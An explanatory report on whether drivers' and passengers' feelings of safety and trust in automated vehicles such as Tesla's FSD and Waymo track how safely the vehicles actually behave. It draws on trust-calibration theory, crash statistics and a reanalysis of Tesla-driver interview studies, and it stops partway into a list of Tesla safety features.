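# Do Perceived Safety and Trust in Automated Vehicles Follow How Safely the Vehicles Behave?

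## Feeling safe, trusting and behaving safely

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Some need a driver to watch the road, and others carry passengers without a driver. Researchers ask the people inside how safe they feel and how much they trust the system, partly to learn who is likely to buy or use one. Makers and regulators often also treat favorable answers as a sign that the vehicle drives well, which is reasonable only if feelings of safety and trust depend on how the vehicle drives.

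Perceived safety and trust do not always depend on how safely the vehicle behaves. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analyses interviews with Tesla drivers. One driver said that at some stop signs, if the car does not slow as soon as expected, they press the brake, which disengages the system. The same driver reported never having felt unsafe while using the system.

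The car's late slowing is an example of safety-relevant behaviour, which is anything a vehicle does that changes the chance or severity of harm, whether or not anyone notices. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels in or near the vehicle. Researchers usually measure it with a rating or infer it from what the person says, and it stayed high at this stop sign. Trust is the attitude that the system will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. We can't tell from the driver's words how much the driver trusted the car. People can feel safe because the car seems competent, or because their own foot is close to a pedal. Another driver in the same interviews had rather little trust in the car but said they felt "very safe" because they almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking.

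Reliance is what a person does with the system, such as leaving it engaged, looking away or not intervening. The driver at the stop sign relied on the car for part of the approach and then stopped. Reliance is a poor guide to trust, because people who are tired or want to try a new version sometimes use a system they distrust, and people who enjoy driving sometimes leave a system they trust switched off.

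Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Drivers who trust a system too much don't watch the road enough, while those who trust it too little may never use a system that would have helped them.

The late braking is also a mismatch, a case in which the vehicle does not do what the person expected or had reason to want. The driver expected earlier braking, but it is unclear whether the driver had reason to want it, because the interview contains no measurement of the approach and the car might have stopped at the line if left alone. If the car was about to run the sign and gave no warning, the error was a silent failure, and the only protection was that the driver happened to be looking.

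### Who is driving

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) summarise how these levels divide driving between the human and the system in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. At Levels 0 to 2 the human is still driving and must supervise constantly, however much the car does, while at Levels 3 to 5 the human is not driving when the system is on. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both together, which is usually called partial automation. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over within its permitted area and conditions, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

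The car at the stop sign was a Level 2 car. Tesla sells two well-known Level 2 systems, a basic one that it introduced as Autopilot and a more capable one, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets. In October 2026 Tesla began to call FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site, according to The Indian Express' *Tesla renames ‘Full Self-Driving’ to ‘Assisted Driving’ in Europe*. Several European regulators had called the old name misleading, and Italian authorities worried that it could lead users to think they had a Level 3 system. Their worry was about trust, which a name can raise without any change in how the car drives. Reports disagree on whether Tesla still uses the name Autopilot. Daily Sabah's *Tesla renames FSD to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe after criticism* reports that Tesla dropped it after legal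 disputes, whereas Centrum.cz's *Tesla v Evropě ustoupila Berlínu a škrtla „Full Self-Driving“* (2026) reports that the basic system keeps it in Europe.

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to US customers in November 2026. Whatever the software is called, it still needs a driver who watches the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). The drivers in the interviews had used FSD Beta, a test version at least about two years older, so their complaints about braking do not describe the current software.

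Level 3 cars are also on sale. Mercedes-Benz offers DRIVE PILOT, which lets the driver hand over the driving for a time under defined conditions, according to Centrum.cz.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a Level 4 driverless taxi service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it operated in 14 US cities in September 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla has a smaller Robotaxi service, separate from the cars it sells. *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (UA.News) reports that the service covers parts of six metropolitan areas and had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026.

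Feeling safe can mean different things in supervised and driverless cars. A Tesla driver may feel safe because of the car, their own readiness to brake, or both. A Waymo passenger cannot brake, so their feeling of safety cannot come from being ready to do so. Passengers also have less control over how much they rely on the car, since their main choice is whether to get in.

### How to measure safe driving

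Crashes per mile, or miles per crash, is the measure closest to what people care about. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports Tesla's figures for North America over 12 months. Tesla counted 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged, about nine times its figure of 660,164 for the average US driver, but only about three times the 2,031,221 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. No independent body has audited the numbers.

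Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. But when the driver at the stop sign brakes in time, there is no collision and the miles count as safe. The figure therefore measures the car and its supervising driver together, and we cannot tell from it what the car would have done alone.

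Crashes are also rare, so researchers who have a few hours of driving to study use measures of how close the vehicle came to one. Time to collision is the time left before two road users would collide if both kept their present course and speed. For a car closing on another in the same lane,

time to collision = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead).

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 30 metres behind one travelling at 20 metres per second, has a time to collision of 6 seconds. Headway is how far a car follows behind the vehicle ahead, in metres or in seconds. Ignoring the length of the vehicle ahead, headway in seconds is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind, which is 1.2 seconds in this example.

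Time to collision and headway can give very different results for the same situation. If two cars both travel at 25 metres per second with 10 metres between them, the gap is not closing, so time to collision indicates no danger. But the headway is only 0.4 seconds, which leaves the follower almost no time to react if the leading car brakes. A study that records only one of these measures can miss danger that the other would have shown.

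Hard braking is a count of the times a vehicle slows more sharply than a threshold that each study has to choose. Interpreting the count requires knowing why the vehicle braked, because braking sharply for a child in the road is appropriate, while braking as sharply for a shadow may cause a rear-end collision.

Interventions, the occasions on which the driver takes over, are easy to count but hard to interpret because they depend on the driver as well as the car. Drivers who trust the car step in less, so the rate can fall because the software has improved or because people have stopped checking. Tesla credits version 15 with a 25-fold improvement in its "critical intervention rate", but it has not said what makes an intervention critical or what it is comparing version 15 with. Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, said the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and shows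 up only over millions of miles. If he is right, drivers could come to feel safer from reading about that improvement but not from experiencing it.

### Meaningful human control

A crash record doesn't show whether any human controls the vehicle in a way that would make them answerable for what it does. The theory of meaningful human control addresses this question. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted humans to stay in control of lethal decisions but had no account of what such control would be. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave one and suggested how it would apply to cars. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions.

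The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on two philosophical accounts to define it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it would have responded to strong reasons to act otherwise. Robert Nozick held that to know something is, roughly, to have a belief that would have been different had the facts been different. Combined, these accounts require that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant facts or reasons changed, so the test covers what the system would do as well as what it did. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. They also mention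 critics who find the whole concept ill-defined.

A system that gets good results for the wrong reasons does not pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by checking for snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car might stop correctly at a certain junction every morning only because the car in front always stops. It would be responding neither to the sign nor to the road authority's reasons for putting it there.

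The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to drivers, designers or legislators. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a system should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A driver's preference for braking early might or might not be among the reasons the system should follow. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave it to society to choose which people and reasons count, and treat tracking as a matter of degree. For the question of feelings, human safety reasons matter most, meaning the considerations of drivers, other road users, makers and regulators that favor avoiding harm.

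These people's reasons can conflict. Germany supported Europe-wide approval of Tesla's system on the condition that the car may exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, Daily Sabah reports, while Sweden wanted Tesla to switch the speeding function off, according to Centrum.cz. A car that speeds when its driver wants it to responds to the driver and not to the legislator who set the limit. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and is fully in control of it.

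The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how a car could fail to meet this condition. The maker knows the system's limits but passes responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions, while the driver accepts that responsibility and badly overestimates what the car can do. The driver's trust is poorly calibrated, so calibration matters for tracing as well as for comfort.

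Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sorted the reasons a car might respond to. They took three levels of the driving task from the traffic psychologist John Michon and added norms and values above them. The resulting scale runs from reasons close to what the car is doing now to more distant and general ones. Suryana and colleagues label these reasons operational, tactical, strategic and moral. On a trip home, for example, steering left to begin overtaking a slow lorry is an operational reason, wanting to overtake it is tactical, wanting to get home is strategic, and respecting the traffic regulations throughout is moral.

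An automated car can respond to a driver's immediate commands but fail to serve the driver's broader goals. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path and crashed into it, killing the Tesla's driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car was responsive to operational reasons, since it would have stopped had the driver braked in time. It was not responsive to his more distant reason, which was to arrive alive, because it missed the lorry and did not slow down and pull over when he failed to react to repeated warnings. He had not touched the controls for a long time, which shows that he relied heavily on the car but does not establish how safe he felt.

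### Three questions about feelings

The claim that people's feelings are a good guide to safety can mean that the feelings change when the vehicle's behaviour changes, that people are as confident in the vehicle as its safety warrants, or that the feelings show whether the vehicle responds to human safety reasons. None of these implies either of the others.

Suppose a driver rates their trust in a car at 9 out of 10, and the rating falls to 8 after an update makes the car brake later. The rating moved in the right direction, but if the car now misses one stop sign in fifty, 8 is still much too high for a driver who is thinking of looking at a phone. Another driver may have about the right level of trust for a Level 2 system, and be wary enough to watch the road properly, but not notice that the new version brakes half a second later, so their trust doesn't change.

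Responsiveness needs its own evidence. A passenger's confidence in the car that copies the one in front could match the car's record at the junction exactly, yet would not show what it will do the first time the road ahead is empty. Conversely, a passenger who grows uneasy whenever the car passes close to a cyclist has noticed a real failure to respond to the cyclist's safety, even if that passenger's general confidence in the car is far too high.

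## What drivers can learn about safety from experience

People who have just bought an automated car can base their trust only on its reputation, its advertising and their experience of similar cars. Once they start driving it, they can also judge it by how it behaves. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude that depends on this history. In relationships between people, a person's general inclination to trust matters most at the start and less as the relationship progresses. Lee and See think the same may be true of trust in automation, though they found very little research on this.

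They name three kinds of information that trust can rest on. Performance is what the system does, such as stopping at every red light so far. Process is how it works. A driver who knows that a car relies on cameras has reason to be careful when the sun is low, even if nothing has gone wrong in such light yet. Purpose is what the designers built it for, such as driving on motorways rather than city streets. Trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile. A driver who knows little about the software must judge it mainly by its performance, so it matters how much they can learn by watching it.

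### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust poorly calibrated when it doesn't match what a system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. If a car misses one stop sign in fifty, a driver who expects it to stop at all of them overtrusts it, and a driver who expects it to miss half of them distrusts it.

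Resolution is how precisely a driver's trust reflects differences in a car's capability. It is poor when large differences in capability change trust only slightly. For example, a driver's trust would have poor resolution if they rated it 7 out of 10 when the car missed one stop sign in fifty, and only 7.5 after an update made misses a hundred times rarer.

Specificity is the degree to which a driver's trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust a car to keep its lane on the motorway but not to turn across oncoming traffic. With high temporal specificity, if heavy rain makes the car drive worse, their trust falls when the rain starts and recovers when it stops.

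A driver's trust in a car can be about right on average but wrong in most situations. If a car is excellent on motorways and poor at junctions, a driver who trusts it moderately everywhere trusts it too little on motorways and too much at junctions, where the error is more likely to get someone hurt. An overall trust rating would make this driver look well calibrated.

Lee and See also cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed little. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do. In a 1993 experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability, while the comparison group detected 18.7%.

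Whether a trust score is well calibrated depends on how the system performs. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, consider trust calibrated only if it exactly matches the system's actual performance, so researchers have to measure that performance too. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, offer a guideline for reading trust scores without measuring performance. They surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments, and they argue that trust should generally be moderate to high, with complete trust a possible sign of overtrust. That warning is sensible for a Level 2 car, which no driver should trust completely. But a driver with a moderate score can still overtrust a car that misses one stop sign in fifty, and nobody could tell from the score. Beltrão and colleagues themselves want researchers to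 interpret scores in context.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 cases and rated their trust in every prediction, and the researchers compared these ratings with the system's accuracy on the same cases. They found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but their models of calibration over time did not give reliable estimates. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so they had less feedback than a driver who sees whether the car stops. They were in much the same position as a driver who brakes before finding out whether the car would have stopped.

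Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrating trust also requires a stable and knowable standard of trustworthiness. They object mainly to applying the idea of calibration to ill-defined decisions, and whether a car stops at a sign is well defined. Still, an update can suddenly change how well a car drives, and one driver covers too few miles to observe how often rare failures occur.

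### What a clean year is worth

Suppose that one car makes a dangerous failure once every 10,000 miles on average and a safer car makes one every 100,000 miles, and that failures occur independently of one another. If f is the chance of a failure in any given mile, then

chance of no failure in n miles = (1 − f)^n.

For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, the chance of a clean year is 37% in the less safe car and about 90% in the safer one. A clean year is only about 2.5 times as likely in the safer car (0.905 ÷ 0.368), although that car is ten times as safe. A driver who initially thought they were equally likely to have either car should be 71% sure after one clean year that they have the safer one. They would need about 33,000 clean miles to be 95% sure.

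A failure that the driver notices is stronger evidence about a car's safety than a year without failures. Exactly one failure in 10,000 miles is about four times as likely in the less safe car as in the safer one.

A driver can learn almost nothing about a car's risk of a fatal crash from one year of driving. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the latest official US rate, for the first half of 2026, is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. If we treat each death as a separate fatal crash, the chance of driving 10,000 miles in a year without one is 99.990% at that rate and 99.980% at twice that rate. A year without a fatal crash is therefore only about 1.0001 times as likely in the safer car. A driver who was 50% sure that their car had the lower rate should be 50.003% sure after one such year, and about 50.15% sure after sixty.

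The exact rate hardly affects how informative a clean year is. Some crashes kill more than one person, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths. Rates also tend to be lower in the first half of the year than in the second. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), a projection by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the rate for the whole of 2025 at 1.10.

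The same holds for less severe crashes. Even if the software accounted for all of FSD's claimed threefold advantage over manually driven Teslas, a year without a major collision would be only about 1.003 times as likely with FSD as with manual driving, so Tesla owners can't confirm or refute the claim from their own driving.

### How many miles would be enough

Companies can pool the miles of many cars, but they need a lot of them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many. They start from a fleet that has no failures at all. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles give a confidence C that the car is at least that reliable, where

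C = 1 − R^n.

For 95% confidence, n is about three times the average distance between failures at the rate the company wants to rule out. The driver in the earlier example would need about 300,000 miles without a failure, or thirty years of driving, to establish with that confidence that their car fails no more than once per 100,000 miles.

Kalra and Paddock took human drivers in 2013 as their benchmark. Their results, all at 95% confidence, were these:

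| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

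A fleet must drive further to show that it matches human drivers as they become safer. At the 2026 rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 294 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before selling them. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, which would have needed 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, the lowest threshold for deaths. Fleets have since grown larger. In September 2026, Waymo was giving about 1.5 million rides a month in California alone. If those rides averaged 5 miles each, they would add up to 275 million miles in about three years. A large service already on the road could therefore reach the lowest threshold, although 11 billion miles would still take over a century at that pace. Waymo would also have changed its software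 many times in those years, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

The commentary site Driverless Future argues that RAND should have divided fatal crashes, not deaths, by miles, which gives 291 million miles instead of 275 million. Using epidemiological methods, Young (2020) found in *Automated Driving System Safety* that fleets in California, the United States and China would need only millions of miles to meet a "Vision Zero" standard for fatal crashes, while Sweden, where such crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion. However, a few million miles without a death can't by themselves show how safe a fleet is, since average human drivers have about a 95% chance of covering 5 million miles without one.

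A safety researcher makes a different objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list. Kalra and Paddock reason as if nobody knew anything about a car except its accident-free miles, whereas developers take many precautions that give some confidence before the car reaches the road. The useful question is then how much confidence the driving adds, which depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand. Drivers who start with different levels of confidence can therefore be right to go on disagreeing after the same experience. After the clean year in the earlier example, someone who was 90% sure of having the safer car should be 96% sure, while someone who was 10% sure should be 21% sure.

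### What drivers can perceive

Drivers can learn about safety from how the car handles ordinary traffic, without waiting for a crash. They feel jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a jolt. They can also see the gap to the vehicle ahead and notice when the car starts braking later than they would have.

Late braking is a good indicator of risk when it leaves little room for error. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that starts to brake 60 metres before a stop line must decelerate at about 1.9 m/s² to stop in time. Starting at 30 metres doubles the required deceleration, and starting at 15 metres raises it to 7.5 m/s², which is close to what tyres can manage on a dry road and too much for many wet ones. A driver who feels the car brake harder and harder at the same junction is learning something about its safety margin.

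The safety of a following gap is harder to judge, because an automated system may react faster than a person and so need less room. In a Level 2 car, that advantage disappears if the system misses the car ahead braking and the driver has to respond. Drivers can also get used to short gaps, because following too closely rarely causes a crash on any given day.

Experiments can test how strongly jerk affects people's ratings, but whether jerk indicates danger depends on its cause, as with hard braking. A jolt may be a warning that the car detected a cyclist late, or it may be mostly harmless because the controller brakes roughly at low speed. The absence of jerk is even less reliable as a sign of safety. A car that fails to detect a stop sign will cross the junction at a steady speed, and a passenger with their eyes closed would feel nothing wrong.

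### Near misses and interventions

Calculations based on crashes may therefore understate what drivers can learn. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) replied to RAND that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. He read RAND's graph as showing that 100 cars could drive enough miles in a year to compare crash rates. Near misses are even more frequent than crashes.

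To see how much they could add, suppose that a car produces 10 near misses a year and another, twice as dangerous, produces 20. If a and b are the numbers expected from the safer and the less safe car, and the driver counts k, then

odds in favour of the less safe car = (b ÷ a)^k × e^(a − b).

A driver who counts 20 near misses in a year has evidence of about 48 to 1 that they are in the less safe car. A count of 10 gives about 22 to 1 for the safer car, and a count of 14 would leave the driver nearly undecided. For the same doubling of risk, a year without a death gave only 1.0001 to 1 for the safer car. If near misses are this common and drivers recognise them, a year is long enough to learn from.

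The calculation assumes that a car with twice as many near misses also has twice as many serious crashes. This is plausible if both come from following too closely or braking too late, but less plausible if the car handles ordinary traffic well and can't recognise some rare object. The Tesla that failed to recognise a lorry across its path in 2016 could have driven for months without meeting a lorry in that position, and its driver would have had no near misses to count.

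Interventions are frequent too, but many of them are precautions. Kalra and Paddock describe how, in testing, engineers can analyse what the car would have done if a trained operator had not taken over, and whether it would have crashed. Ordinary drivers can't do that analysis. Suppose the safer car needs 10 interventions a year and the less safe one needs 20, and that the driver also brakes 80 times out of caution in either car. The totals then average 90 and 100. A count of 100 is only about 1.7 times as likely in the less safe car as in the safer one, because the unnecessary interventions hide most of the difference.

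Drivers also have to notice what goes wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Until then, the crew could have taken each hour as more evidence that the system worked.

If an automated car runs a stop sign at an empty junction while the driver is looking at a phone, the driver experiences another junction without trouble, and their trust may rise when the error should have lowered it. If a driver notices only one failure in ten, a car that fails every 10,000 miles seems to fail every 100,000. More driving does not correct this, because drivers cannot learn from failures they don't notice.

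Trust can make the problem worse, because drivers who trust a car more tend to watch it less. If the driver of the car with 20 near misses a year starts to notice only half of them, they will count 10, the number an attentive driver would count in the safer car. Unless they allow for the near misses they overlooked, they will take this count as evidence of about 22 to 1 that their car is the safer one, and may watch the road even less.

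## What Tesla drivers said when the car did not do what they expected

Drivers learn only from the failures they notice, so their reactions to those failures matter. Sina Nordhoff, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited the drivers through online Tesla communities on sites such as Reddit, Facebook and Discord (*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, 2023). In video calls averaging 78 minutes, each driver worked through a list of questions with little help from the interviewer, answering separately for Autopilot and FSD Beta.

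Most of these drivers were enthusiasts. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports that 91% were men, 30% were engineers, and most used the systems almost every day. On average they had 27 months' experience with Autopilot and 8 months' with FSD Beta. One engineer, who loved testing such systems, said: "If it's driving me off a cliff, I could care less." People who had given up on the software were less likely to be in a Tesla forum or to spend over an hour discussing it, so the interviews probably overstate how often drivers stay comfortable after the car surprises them.

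Several papers use these interviews. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) uses them to study why automated driving gets interrupted, and *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses them to study misuse. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker used them to study trust. Suryana and colleagues wrote two papers on meaningful human control, and Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), includes both along with a simulator experiment. The interview papers all draw on the same 103 people, who were describing the software of 2022, so agreement among the papers is not replication.

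### How often feelings went with mismatches

Suryana and colleagues (2024) asked whether drivers felt safe and trusted the car when it did what they expected. They analysed 99 of the interviews and left out the other four, which were in German, to avoid translation errors (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*). The 2024 paper describes all the drivers as FSD Beta users, but according to Nordhoff and Hagenzieker 18% had only Autopilot. Many of the quoted remarks are about Autopilot, and the results do not separate the two systems.

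The researchers first removed common words from the transcripts and reduced the rest to their basic forms. A program then searched for words about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Whenever it found one, it checked the next 20 words for a word about safety or trust. Because the common words were gone, those 20 words could cover a much longer stretch of speech. The researchers then read each passage and decided whether the driver felt positive or negative, and whether the car had done what the driver expected. If it had, they counted the driver's reasons as tracked.

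This use of the tracking condition covers only the driver's operational and tactical reasons, such as wanting the car to brake earlier or change lanes smoothly, and not the reasons of cyclists, regulators or anyone else. If the car did not track one of the driver's reasons, that is a mismatch from the driver's point of view, whether or not the car did anything dangerous.

The search words also affected what the researchers found. The words for perceived safety were "safe", "happy", "relax", "comfort" and "glad", and those for trust were "trust", "distract", "rely", "trustworthy" and "comfort". The program found "unsafe" because it contains "safe", but it would have missed a driver who said only that the braking was scary. "Comfort" is on both lists, so a driver who called the car comfortable could count as trusting it.

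Each cell of the table gives the number of mentions in which the car tracked the driver's reasons, followed by the number in which it did not. The totals were added for this report.

| Driving task | Safe | Unsafe | Trust | Lack of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Braking | 19 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Changing lanes | 9 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
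| Keeping in lane | 11 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 41 / 13 | 0 / 37 | 22 / 2 | 1 / 9 |

In all 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, the car had not done what the driver expected. In 41 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe (76%), it had. In these data, feeling unsafe was therefore a more reliable sign that the car had departed from the driver's expectations than feeling safe was that it had met them. Trust showed no such difference. It went with tracked reasons in 22 of 24 mentions, and lack of trust went with untracked reasons in 9 of 10.

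Drivers mentioned a mismatch together with a feeling about safety 50 times, and in 13 of those mentions they felt safe. Looking for mismatches only where drivers reported unease would have missed about a quarter of these mentions.

The perfect score for unease is partly due to the questions. The interviewer asked drivers to describe situations in which they typically felt unsafe, which people will usually answer by naming something the car did wrong. The interviewer did not ask about times when the car drove just as they wanted and they felt unsafe anyway. The search also required a word about a driving task, so it would tend to miss a driver who was nervous about the rain or other people's driving.

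The mentions are not independent observations either, because one driver can supply several. For instance, one driver felt unsafe about both lane changes and acceleration, and made much the same complaint each time, that the car did not drive like a human. If the 37 mentions of feeling unsafe were independent, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 8% of such mentions occur without a mismatch (1 − 0.05^(1/37)). If they came from only 15 drivers, each of whom always described the same pattern, the limit would be 18%. The percentages also don't measure how often anything happens on the road, because drivers rarely mention the thousands of times the car braked normally and they felt nothing.

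### Why some drivers stayed comfortable

Suryana and colleagues partly attribute the exceptions to how easily drivers could take over. The driver at the stop sign and the one who kept a foot on the accelerator were both ready to override the car. A third driver tapped the brakes or moved the stalk whenever they felt "unsafe or even uncertain", constantly switched in and out of FSD, and became more comfortable the more they drove. Suryana and colleagues suggest that taking over reduces the risk drivers perceive and so protects their trust.

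Such comfort may be reasonable, but it would not show that a car had become worse. If an update makes a car brake late twice as often, a driver who steps in every time may feel as safe as before.

Past good experience is another explanation. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker quote the driver at the stop sign describing a road trip on which the steering wheel resisted a lane change because another car was there. The driver believed this had prevented a minor collision, and so may have given little weight to one late stop. The driver also felt safer because the screen showed what the car detected.

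The wider evidence on experience is mixed. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker counted how often words about experience occurred near words about trust and safety. They found 95 cases with high trust and 2 with low trust, but 134 with feeling safe and 133 with feeling unsafe. These counts don't separate good experiences from bad ones, so we can't infer from them whether experience made anyone feel safer. They do suggest that drivers can trust the car after long use and still have moments of fear.

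Some drivers also believed that the car drove better than they did. One felt safe on the freeway and liked that the car kept its turn signal on for the whole lane change, whereas human drivers sometimes give only a couple of blinks. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues classified both drivers' reasons as untracked because the car had not behaved as the drivers expected.

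Neither case seems like a failure. Signalling for the whole lane change is, if anything, safer, and the driver who ended up in the faster lane didn't get the manoeuvre they expected but did get their broader aim of arriving sooner. If we count these two mentions as tracked reasons, feeling safe went with tracked reasons in 43 of 54 mentions, or 80%. The exceptions therefore include pleasant surprises as well as errors that the driver had to correct, and only the errors show that a driver can feel safe when the car performs badly.

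One driver was the opposite exception and lacked trust although the car had tracked their reasons. This driver thought Autopilot could probably brake faster than they could in an emergency, but said they still had to assess the situation and rely on themselves. Suryana and colleagues point out that Tesla told users to pay constant attention and be ready to act. Some of the distrust in these interviews may just be drivers following that instruction. Another driver, interviewed by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, said they were "by definition" not allowed to trust the system.

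### Did failures in danger always lower trust?

Suryana and colleagues write in their abstract that when the car failed to perform an expected manoeuvre in a dangerous situation, this "always" resulted in low trust and a perceived lack of safety. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they describe only an association in potentially dangerous situations. Suryana repeats "always" in the dissertation.

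The published table cannot support that claim because it has no column for danger. It sorts mentions only by driving task, feeling and whether the car tracked the driver's reasons. Suryana and colleagues also did not define when a situation counts as dangerous, for example by setting a minimum time to collision, and the interviews would not have provided the measurements needed to apply such a threshold.

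The evidence comes mainly from drivers who were already uneasy. One driver felt most unsafe when joining a highway, because the car was bad at matching the speed of other vehicles. Another did not trust the car at highway entrances because it crept forward into traffic, or seemed about to go when the gap was small, and the driver had to slam on the brakes. In both cases, danger plausibly led to unease or distrust. But to show that danger always has this effect, the researchers would have needed to identify dangerous situations first and then look at how every driver in them felt.

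At least two drivers do not fit the claim. One braked for a stop sign because the car slowed too late, and still felt safe, although a car that does this may enter a junction in front of other traffic. Another driver had to brake when a truck turned into their lane, not having realised how long its trailer was. That driver went on to say "you can get pretty comfortable with it and pretty relaxed", and that they were less tired at the end of a trip.

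Both situations can count as dangerous even though the drivers braked in time. Otherwise, almost nothing that an attentive driver corrects would count as dangerous, including the car that crept into the highway. If we instead called a situation dangerous only if the driver felt unsafe, the claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about whether feelings follow danger.

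The truck driver is a clearer exception for perceived safety than for trust. Suryana and colleagues counted the remark as trust, apparently because of the word "comfortable". But Nordhoff and Hagenzieker quote the same participant as saying, "I am a cautious person, so I never trust it completely." This driver seems to have been both comfortable and wary, which is a sensible way to supervise a Level 2 car. That combination is hard to record in a table that classifies each remark as either trust or a lack of it.

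These two drivers show that people are not always upset when the car fails in a dangerous situation, but we cannot tell from the interviews how common such reactions are. There are good reasons to give dangerous situations more weight than ordinary driving, but the interviews do not provide them.

### Checking the drivers' accounts against Tesla's specifications

In 2025 Suryana and colleagues went back to the same 99 interviews with a different test of what the car had done. Instead of asking only whether it had met the driver's expectations, they compared the driver's description with Tesla's own account of how the feature should work. They examined four safety features:

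- automatic emergency braking, which brakes for vehicles or obstacles in the car's path
- forward and side collision warning, which alerts the driver to a possible collision
- lane departure avoidance, which applies corrective steering to help keep the car in its lane
- blind spot monitoring, which warns of vehicles the driver may not see when changing lanes.

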